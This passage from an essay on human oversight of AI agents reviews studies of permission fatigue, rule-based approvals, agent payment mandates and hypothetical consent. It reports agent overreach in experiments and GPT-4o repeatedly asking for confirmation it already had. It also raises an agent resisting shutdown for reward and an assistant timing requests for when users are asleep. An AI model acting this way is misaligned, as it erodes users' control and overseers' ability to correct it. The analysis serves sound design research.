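If people stop reading requests, a designer could ask them to decide once, before the work begins. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

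One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model reviewed each action and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Rules written in advance |
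|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The "ask" rules turned 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions into requests, and participants approved 133 of them. Their "allow" rules let through another 15. All the actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for that class would have stopped them without interfering with the assigned tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one.

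The reason this group approved so many requests is less clear. People who had chosen "never" received no requests about those actions, so the people still answering were probably more permissive. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps participants felt they had already dealt with the risk by writing rules, though Yan did not ask them why they approved requests. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 actions that matched an example they had answered "never" to before the simulation, which could mean carelessness or a change of mind once they saw the details.

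Yan randomly assigned the first 94 participants to groups and later recruited more for the rules group alone. The result was similar when only the first 94 were counted. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the rules group still did significantly worse than the group asked to approve every action, but not than the group with automated review. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so this feeling is a poor guide to how much a permission system stops.

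The study gives little support to the idea that people will settle their limits in advance if given the chance. A standing permission set to "ask" leaves the decision for later. The four classes may also have been too broad for people to choose a firmer setting, since three of them contained both required actions and overreach. Someone who chose "never" for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass.

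### Why the two studies rank people differently

Human approval did far worse than automated review in Anthropic's study and slightly better in Yan's. The results differ mainly because Anthropic's automated system could block a command by itself, while Yan's could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. Yan's system referred all seven overreach actions, so people made the final decision about each one. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions that the tasks required.

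The people in the two studies also performed very differently. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when every action needed their approval, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants faced only 18 requests, but this explains little of the gap, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early in their sessions. Expertise doesn't explain it either, since the people without software backgrounds did better. The seriousness of the actions should have helped Anthropic's testers, because the commands they reviewed were clearly dangerous, whereas the overreach in Yan's study included things like a lounge pass nobody had requested.

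Attention is a more likely explanation. Yan's participants only had to judge actions described in plain language, and more than a third of those actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding session and saw one bad command among many ordinary ones.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Players had chosen to take part and knew the game was testing whether they could spot threats, so they were unusually alert. Even so, only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved everything.

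In ordinary work, dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, a careful person spends more than four hours reading requests for each dangerous one they find. Few people will keep that up, and it isn't obvious that they should.

What counts as a mistake also differs between the studies. Anyone who approved the dangerous command made a mistake, but a participant who allowed the lounge pass may have wanted it, and saying yes authorized it. Yan classified actions by whether the assigned task called for them, so the approval rates measure how readily people extend an agent's authority, which they are entitled to do, rather than how often they regretted it.

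### What people look at

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle requests from AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. Some look only at the name of the file or the title of the command.

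How carefully they check a request depends on the action involved. More than three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Two-thirds were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. These are sensible shortcuts, but they let through harmful actions that look routine, and they work less well as requests become familiar. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after seeing many similar requests "stopped caring". Another said that with three hours left to deliver, they almost abandoned review, reading nothing and only testing the result before shipping it.

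Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. This matters most for an agent that infers preferences from approvals. If Emily approves forty deletions because she is tired, the agent may infer that she wants similar messages deleted and stop asking. Her fatigue, which had already weakened her control over each deletion, would then have ended the requests altogether.

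A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A simple "deny" button doesn't show whether the user means "not with that command" or "don't do this at all".

People who carefully review an agent's finished work don't necessarily take the same care over its requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve without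 close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who reported none). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might be more likely both to hear of such problems and to approve quickly.

These surveys rely on what people say about themselves, but records of code reviews also suggest that people scrutinize less over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also made 22% fewer comments on particular lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. The AI-written code may have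 improved, in which case some of the extra trust was deserved.

Careless reviewers may also feel confident. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. They missed the fault in 43 of 71 tasks with such code, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An "Are you sure?" prompt would have caught few of these mistakes.

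### What makes a yes informative

The most direct way to protect users' attention is to ask less often. According to Michael and Roesner, commercial agents tend to offer either frequent requests or automated review that users can barely inspect or control. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted agents to ask more selectively. For example, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% when instructions were ambiguous.

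Asking people less often doesn't guarantee better answers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught half of the hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that alertness can fade after very little uneventful work. Designers who cut requests also have to choose which ones to keep, and users can't correct mistakes in decisions they never see.

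The requests that remain should show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever the script contains.

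*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much having better information helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the sending tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

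Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
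| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People were about 1.7 times as likely to approve a safe request as an unsafe one when they saw the short description, and about 3.5 times as likely when the consequence was stated. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. The statement came from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, so an agent with a reason to slant its request could not simply write a more flattering version.

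People took twice as long to decide with the fullest display as with the short description, and they found the work more demanding. Few would accept that for hundreds of requests a day, so requests can be this informative only if there are fewer of them. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and they warn that habituation may become the main danger when unsafe requests are rare.

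Asking people to approve a plan can reduce the number of requests and make the consequences easier to see, since the steps appear together. People can also change part of a plan instead of accepting or refusing all of it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), for example, users could add, delete or split an assistant's proposed steps before it carried them out. They can't do this if the assistant asks only at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since one early error can spread through the later work.

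A plan can also make later requests easier to judge. Suppose Emily approves a plan to archive old promotions and delete nothing. If the assistant then asks to delete 40 messages, the software can show her that the request departs from the plan, which gives her a reason to stop and read it. She wouldn't have that reason if she had already answered 39 separate questions about deleting promotions.

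## What an agent should do when the person is silent or absent

A request that clearly explains how the assistant wants to depart from Emily's plan protects her only if she can read it. If she is asleep or on a flight, the assistant has to decide whether to act or wait without her answer.

### Four ways to have no answer

The assistant may not have asked Emily yet, may have asked and heard nothing, or may have no way to reach her. She may have left instructions before she went. Each design handles these cases differently.

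| Situation | Permission-only agent | Preference-inferring agent | Gated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't asked | Does what existing grants cover and asks about the rest | Acts if it is confident enough, otherwise asks | Asks about actions behind the gate and uses its own estimate for the rest |
| The agent has asked and heard nothing | Waits | Revises its estimate and may then act | Holds back the gated action |
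| The agent can't reach the person | Leaves the action undone, unless the person appointed a deputy | Acts on its best estimate, or waits if waiting looks better | Holds back the gated action, unless the person named another approver |
| The person left instructions | Follows them and stops where they end | Treats them as evidence and may depart from them | Follows them where they settle the approval in advance |

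An agent can usually message the person to ask for permission, so acting without asking is hard to excuse when a mistake would be serious. Once it has asked, waiting for an answer delays the work, possibly for days if it can't reach the person. An agent that acts on inferred preferences avoids the delay but risks a mistake that nobody is there to stop. Instructions left in advance reduce both problems, but only in the situations they cover.

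*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a design manual, recommends that every approval request show what will happen if the user doesn't respond. The manual's default is for the agent to pause.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes Proactivity-Gym, a test environment in which users are sometimes unreachable. While a simulated user sleeps, messages don't arrive and approval requests get no decision, so an agent that expects to need approval overnight has a reason to ask before bedtime. When the user is awake, a fixed program decides whether to approve, decline or defer each request. A language model only words the reply, so a loosely phrased answer can't grant extra permission.

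### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that Emily wants it to delete a folder of old drafts. It sends her a message and waits an hour. There is a 30% chance that she sees the message in that time. If she sees it and doesn't want the folder deleted, she objects 90% of the time, and if she does want it deleted, she never objects.

If she doesn't want the deletion, the chance of an objection is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the chance of silence is 0.73. If she wants it, silence is certain. Bayes' rule then gives

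P(wants it | silence) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.73) ≈ 0.85

An hour of silence has raised the assistant's confidence from 80% to only about 85%, mainly because Emily probably never saw the message. If the software showed that she had opened it, the assistant's confidence would be almost 98%. Two more unanswered messages would raise it to 91% if she had an independent 30% chance of seeing each one, but they would add nothing if she was on a flight and missed all three.

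The example also assumes that Emily doesn't reply when she agrees. If she would say yes 90% of the time to a request she liked, silence would be equally likely whether or not she agreed, and the estimate would stay at 80%. If she were more likely to reply when she agreed than when she objected, silence would be evidence against the deletion.

Whether 85% is enough depends on how much harm a mistake and a delay would each do. Suppose a wrong deletion would do Emily 10 units of harm, and waiting until she answers in the morning would do 1.8. Before the assistant sends the message, the expected harm from deleting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it waits. After an hour of silence, the expected harm falls to about 1.5, so an agent that infers preferences deletes the folder. A permission-only agent keeps waiting, which by this estimate leaves Emily about 0.3 worse off.

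Whether Emily can undo the action usually matters far more than whether she has replied. Silence changes the decision here only because the loss from delay is between 1.5 and 2. If the drafts were irreplaceable and worth 1,000, the expected loss would still be about 154 after the silence, and both agents would wait. If Emily could easily restore the folder from a bin, the loss from a mistake might be only 1, and the inferring agent would have had no reason to wait.

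### When silence could count as a yes

On the permission view, neither 85% nor 98% amounts to permission. Silence could count as permission only if Emily had agreed beforehand that it would. Some book clubs work this way, sending members the month's selection unless they decline it. The members' earlier agreement gives the club standing permission on a condition, and their silence only meets that condition.

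Such an agreement would have to specify which actions it covers, how long Emily has to object and where the notice will appear. In the example above, 73% of the deletions she doesn't want go ahead if the time limit runs from when the assistant sends the message, compared with 10% if it runs from when she opens it. Counting from sending would also create an influence incentive, because an assistant scored on finished work would gain by sending requests at three in the morning, when she is unlikely to see them.

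The assistant also can't infer that agreement from Emily's past silence. She may have let twenty requests lapse because she was busy. Similarly, Salerno and colleagues say people may keep clicking "allow" because they need to get on with their work. If Emily has clearly agreed that silence counts as approval, and the response period starts when she opens the request, silence could reasonably authorize archiving. It is a poor basis for permanent deletion, since one unwanted deletion in ten would still go through.

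### Clues in what people leave behind

An assistant that can't ask Emily what she wants can still infer some of her preferences from how she has left her mailbox. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates the idea with a house of cards. A visitor knows not to knock it down because someone must have built it, and nobody would go to that much trouble without caring about it. An elaborately sorted folder of tax records is similar evidence that Emily cares about how it is arranged.

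Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into an algorithm. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The robot considers many possible sets of preferences *θ*. For each one, it works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the room in its present state *s*₀ if she had been acting on those preferences:

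P(*s*₀ | *θ*) = the total probability, given *θ*, of every past that ends in *s*₀

If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have walked through this one by now, so the intact vase suggests that she does mind. The robot adds the preferences it inferred to the task it was given and walks around the vase.

An intact vase, like an unanswered message, shows what a person wants only if they would have acted differently had they wanted something else. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase to a place Alice would never have passed, the robot broke it. The robot avoided the vase once they stopped giving it Alice's starting position, because it then considered pasts in which the vase had been in her way. Similarly, the inbox Emily sorts every day is better evidence of her preferences than an archive she hasn't opened since 2014.

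The algorithm assumes that the robot has an accurate model of how its world works, that a programmer has listed the features that might matter, and that the robot has a good estimate of how long Alice has been acting. When the robot overestimated that time, it still learned what to avoid but was worse at learning what to do. For example, two apples in a basket suggest much less interest in apples if Alice has been acting for 100 steps than if she has been acting for only a few.

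A robot that learns what to do may also do things nobody requested. In another test, a robot with no instructions saw apples in a basket beside some trees and began harvesting. Shah and colleagues counted this as a success but weren't sure it was desirable, since a robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one its user had set. They suggest the robot could instead use its inferences to tell the user about conflicts and ask more questions, which would make it closer to a gated agent.

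In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained one neural network to learn the features, so that no programmer had to list them. They trained others to simulate backwards from the present, so that the program didn't have to consider every possible past. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance the cheetah fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. A simpler program that just tried to keep resembling the snapshots did better at making the cheetah run backwards. Lindner and colleagues point out that a messy room may only mean that Bob is too busy to clean it, and that several people usually shape the same surroundings. Both problems arise when an agent tries to infer preferences from a shared mailbox full of unread newsletters.

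### Penalties on side effects

A more cautious default is to penalise an agent for changing things, without trying to work out which changes people mind. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises an agent for making future states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be anything the user wants, and penalises changes in its ability to achieve them:

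Penalty = the sum over auxiliary goals of |ability after acting − ability after doing nothing|

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to find any tax record on request, and the assistant would score 10 on it by doing nothing. Deleting the tax folder lowers that score to 0, a penalty of 10. Archiving the folder makes the records slightly slower to find and lowers the score to 9, a penalty of 1. Suppose also that either action tidies the mailbox, which adds 3 to the assistant's task score. Deleting is then worth 3 − 10 = −7 and archiving is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so the assistant archives. The result also depends on how heavily the designer chooses to weight the penalty. If it counted four times as much, archiving would be worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the assistant would do nothing.

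The choice of baseline also matters. An agent penalised for any difference from the starting state may try to stop changes it didn't cause. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, such a robot immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it in the same place. If the baseline is instead what the world would have been had the agent never acted, an agent that saves a falling vase is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole, so it has a reason to break the vase. Both penalties described above avoid these incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

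When nobody is watching, an agent that expects to be shut down if it does nothing could get more reward by preventing the shutdown. The attainable-utility penalty also discourages this, because it counts increases in the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals as well as decreases, and avoiding shutdown would greatly increase that ability. A penalty only on decreases would not discourage it.

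Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two penalties and with a robot that simply followed its instructions. In the battery test, Alice had used one of two batteries to keep the train running and told the robot only to go to the door. To succeed, the robot also had to use the second battery when the train needed it.

| Method | Vase in the way | Moving train | Apples | Battery | Vase Alice never passed |
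|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions only | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Penalise any change from the start | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Penalise lost reachability | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Infer preferences from the room | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

These worlds are small and invented, but they show each method's trade-offs. The penalties protected the vase even though there was no evidence about it, but they also prevented side effects that Alice would have welcomed. Neither method establishes that an agent has permission to act. For example, an assistant might archive Emily's folder because the penalty is small, even though she asked only for suggestions.

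These methods never penalize doing nothing, so they also ignore harm from inaction, such as missing a five o'clock deadline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a different baseline, proposed by Kosoy in 2021, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human. By that standard, a missed deadline counts as a loss if Emily would have replied in time. The baseline is harder to apply when she is away, because the assistant has nobody to hand the decision to.

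Later methods are meant to depend less on a designer's guess about how cautious a system should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on the penalty with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes systems that block tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. In that paper's training experiments, no version of the agent learned to ask when a contact's name was ambiguous. Even agents that have learned something about what their tools do may therefore need an external block.

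### Authority granted before leaving

Emily can avoid much of this guesswork by giving instructions before she leaves, provided the agent acts on them. In one of Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests, instructing GPT-4o to seek approval before serious steps cut its success rate on tasks the user had already authorized from 79.2% to 4.2%, because it kept asking for confirmation it already had. If the user had left for the night, it would have waited until morning. The rate was 91.7% when separate software checked the conversation for authorization, though the test had only 24 such tasks.

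An agent also shouldn't treat broad access as a substitute for instructions. Salerno and colleagues interviewed some practitioners whose agents stayed within their permitted folders but still did more than the task required.

For purchases, a user can give an agent authority that other parties can check. Nishant Kaushik is chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for online authentication. He points out that payment systems assume someone is present at the checkout, whereas an agent's user may consent to a purchase that happens later. Google has contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the alliance to address this. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of the protocol's principles.

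AP2 records the user's authority in signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what to buy, and a payment mandate covers how to pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two modes. In direct mode, the user sees the finished basket and signs *closed* mandates, which apply only to that basket. In autonomous mode, the user signs *open* mandates that set constraints, then leaves. When the agent later finds a basket that appears to meet the constraints, it signs closed mandates for that basket.

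A sample purchase in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* involves a pair of limited-edition gold trainers. With Emily as the buyer, it would go like this:

1. Emily tells her agent which shoes she wants. The agent drafts the mandates and repeats back what it thinks she has asked for.
2. A trusted screen, which must not rely on a language model, shows her the terms. She confirms her identity and signs. The checkout mandate allows one pair in women's size 9 from one merchant and expires after an hour. Suppose the payment mandate allows up to $200 on one card. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
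3. Emily leaves. The agent fills a basket and the merchant returns a signed checkout for $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that refer to that exact checkout.
5. The provider of Emily's card details checks the payment against her constraints and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the basket, and its payment processor checks the payment.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can later serve as evidence in a dispute.

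The checks must run in deterministic code, which applies the same rule every time, even if the merchant uses AI elsewhere. If the agent put two pairs in the basket, the merchant's software would reject the order whatever the agent said. The agent also may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the last one, which stops it from buying the shoes twice.

The sample checkout includes 30-day returns. Suppose the merchant has since made the shoes a final sale, and Emily sends back half the shoes she buys. The purchase would still pass every check, because version 0.2 defines checkout constraints only for the merchant and the items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds limits on such things as the amount, the payee, the card and repeated use, but none on returns. A developer could define a constraint for return terms, but only if somebody anticipated the need. Constraints can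 also be too strict. If the merchant listed the same shoes under a new product number, its software would have to reject a purchase that Emily wanted.

According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant or card provider that notices a doubt about a purchase can return an "unresolved constraint" error, which brings the user back to approve the final basket. That turns an autonomous purchase into a direct one, but it doesn't help if the user is on a flight and the shoes they wanted sell out before they can respond.

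The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent enough time for its task. An hour suits the trainers, but AP2 also gives the example of an order to buy shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take months. If Emily bought a similar pair in the meantime and forgot about the order, the mandate would still pass its checks. Under the agency law described earlier, a human agent who knew about the other pair might no longer have authority to buy. A third example asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The payment mandate can enforce the price, but the agent has to translate "near the main stage" into a list of acceptable tickets. Under AP2, the agent therefore still has to infer what Emily wants when it drafts the mandate, and Emily has to notice a bad draft before she signs.

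Withdrawing permission becomes harder when several agents share a task. Jenkins and colleagues warn that another agent may keep acting as if consent still applied, and that companies may already have stored the user's data. AP2 doesn't yet specify how one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another.

### Suspending one action while other work continues

An agent waiting for an answer about one action can keep working on others. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a business system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval. When an agent calls one of those 20, the system saves the request and its details, notifies an approver and gives the agent a reference number. The agent can then do other tasks or plan an alternative. If the approver agrees, the system resumes the saved action where it stopped.

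*Faramesh* (2026) presents a control layer that checks a suspended action again under the current policy after a person approves it. The approval is one more fact in that check and doesn't release the action directly. A deadline can also end the suspension, but the action still can't run unless the policy permits it.

Suppose an assistant asks Emily on Monday for permission to delete 40 promotional emails, and she approves on Wednesday. Pan and Hou's saved copy ensures that the assistant deletes the 40 she saw, not others that have arrived since. But if she replied to one of them on Tuesday, the saved copy won't show it. A second check could catch the reply if the policy covers messages with recent replies. A designer could use both methods, saving the request Emily approved and then checking that it is still safe to carry out.

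Pan and Hou tested their design in only one company's system, and their comparison with an ordinary interface changed many features at once, so it doesn't show how much suspending actions helped. The benefit depends on how much of the remaining work is independent of the suspended action. An assistant waiting for approval to delete promotions can still sort receipts, but it can't yet report how much storage space the deletion freed. If the suspended action is a reply due at five o'clock, the assistant can finish every other task and still miss the deadline.

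## Whether an accurate prediction can replace a person's own authorization

An assistant that misses the five o'clock deadline while waiting for Emily's answer may have already known what she would say. No real assistant can be certain of this, but imagining one that is certain helps separate two reasons for asking. The first is that the assistant might guess wrong, which wouldn't apply if its predictions were always right. The second, if it exists, is that a person's agreement accomplishes something that a correct prediction of it can't.

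### If the assistant always knew the answer

Suppose the assistant can predict with certainty that Emily would agree to delete forty promotions. Asking her would interrupt her and lead to the same deletion, so by the earlier calculation it gains nothing and burdens her by *c*. Anyone who thinks the point of asking is to get people what they want should conclude that nothing is lost if the assistant deletes the promotions without asking.

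Emily may also want to be asked. David Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Predicting the colleague's answer isn't enough here. But a perfect predictor would also predict the resentment (*d* in the earlier calculation) and would ask first if the resentment outweighed the interruption.

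The two views therefore disagree only when Emily wouldn't mind, or would mind less than she minds the interruption. A defender of permission says that the assistant should ask even then, because consenting means using a power to make something permissible, and that power has no effect until someone uses it. As Enoch puts the objection, we don't give a medal to someone who would have won. Predicting that Emily wouldn't mind doesn't remove the need to ask, since giving up her right to be asked is another use of the same power, and she hasn't used it.

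Someone who cares only about preferences can reply that asking is an empty formality when the prediction is accurate. If the power to authorize exists to help people get what they want, it has served its purpose once they have it. The two sides then disagree about what consent is for.

### Contracts nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known attack on hypothetical agreement in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had argued for two principles of justice on the grounds that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

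In one of Dworkin's examples, two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in and says that the other, who is about to win, would have agreed to this if asked before the game. Dworkin thinks the real argument is that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible, and that the imaginary agreement adds nothing. If the assistant tells Emily "you would have agreed", its real argument must likewise be that the deletion was a good idea.

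The timing of the forecast matters too. Suppose someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because they didn't know it was valuable. If they learn its value on Tuesday, no court should make them sell it for $100 on Wednesday. It also matters why the person would have agreed. The poker player might have accepted the rule only because the other player insisted, and can feel lucky that nobody proposed it. Similarly, a perfect predictor of Emily's clicks would predict that she approves almost anything at the end of a long day, but that wouldn't justify deleting her mail.

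Dworkin makes one exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would consent. The man's likely consent helps to justify the transfusion even if he later condemns it, perhaps after a religious conversion. Dworkin says the man "has lost nothing" by not being consulted, because he would have agreed at the time and in those circumstances. This reasoning would seem to cover Emily at her desk as well as the unconscious man. Defenders of permission, who often like Dworkin's remark about contracts, need a reason to treat the two cases differently, and Dworkin doesn't give one.

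### Two things that consent protects

Enoch first has to show that hypothetical consent can matter at all. If deleting promotions is permissible because Emily would agree, and she would agree because they clutter her mailbox, then the clutter seems to justify the deletion by itself. Enoch replies with a comparison from science. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but an explanation in biology may need only the fact that it dissolves. Similarly, a doctor needs to know only that an unconscious patient would agree to a transfusion, whether she would agree because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or hopes to finish a philosophy paper.

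Whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on why actual consent matters. Enoch identifies two reasons it matters. The first is *nonalienation*, a person's interest in living by commitments they regard as their own. The second is *sovereignty*, their interest in having the final say over certain decisions, whatever they decide.

To illustrate nonalienation, Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it, and the other is afraid of needles but doesn't identify with that fear. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the patient who fears needles, but finds it morally problematic to treat the Christian Scientist, because doing so attacks something central to who she is. A hypothetical answer can therefore protect nonalienation if it reflects what the person deeply cares about. A program that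 predicted only the patients' answers would predict "no" for both.

Sovereignty is different because hypothetical consent can't satisfy a person's interest in it. Enoch's daughter sometimes won't pass him the salt because she is concerned about his health. Salt isn't central to his identity, but once he insists, the decision is his, whatever he would have decided in other conditions. The interest in sovereignty has much less force when a patient is unconscious and can't decide anything, so defenders of permission can accept Dworkin's exception without extending it to Emily.

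Emily's promotional emails are closer to the salt example than to the transfusion. She asked only for suggestions, so the decision was still hers. A perfect predictor that deletes the messages takes that decision from her, even though the result suits her. How serious this is depends on the decision. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent in sex, and can hardly do so in politics. At the other extreme, he cites Tom Dougherty's example of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. A defender of inference could say that archiving promotions is about as harmless, especially as Emily can reverse it and so keeps the final say. This defence fails for permanent deletion because she cannot reverse it.

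### Patients who can't answer

Doctors and philosophers have argued for years about whether hospitals should use predictions when patients can't make their own decisions. A relative or other surrogate usually chooses for the patient under a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this decision should be followed.

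Surrogates often mispredict what patients would want. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, the patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. More than 90% of the 151 situations involved life-sustaining treatment. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They were more accurate in situations involving the patient's current health (79%) than in those involving dementia (58%). A single informal conversation about the patient's wishes didn't improve their predictions.

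In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the plan to survey many people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences, then use the correlations to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that even an accurate estimate would fail to respect the patient, because it would come from facts about other people.

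Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version of the population-level predictor in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would further train a large language model on one person's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and similar material. The paper begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The population-level predictor might indicate that most women like her would refuse it, while the personalised one might indicate, based on her own writing, that she would want it.

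This answers the complaint about other people's data, but critics raised further objections:

- *A machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons.* Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him she wanted, few people would object that he doesn't fully understand why.
- *Patients may care how others work out their wishes.* Someone might not want a program to infer their views on life support from old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people choose in advance whether to use a predictor, which material it may draw on and how much weight it should have.
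- *Satisfying a preference isn't the same as respecting autonomy.* Diaz Milian (2025) finds this a fundamental flaw in the current design, and proposes using the predictor to help people write a living will. In a similar proposal, the predictor would fill in an advance directive for the person to edit and approve while they still can.

The last of these proposals makes the predictor something like a gated agent, so it can't help S, who can no longer approve anything.

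Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a different objection to the personalised predictor. If a patient's messages show what they wanted, doctors and relatives would do better to read those messages with their dates and context. Training removes that context, so a joke can count as much as a serious remark. If the messages show nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from its general training data and may still sound like the patient. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds the patient's own statements for and against a treatment and shows them word for word.

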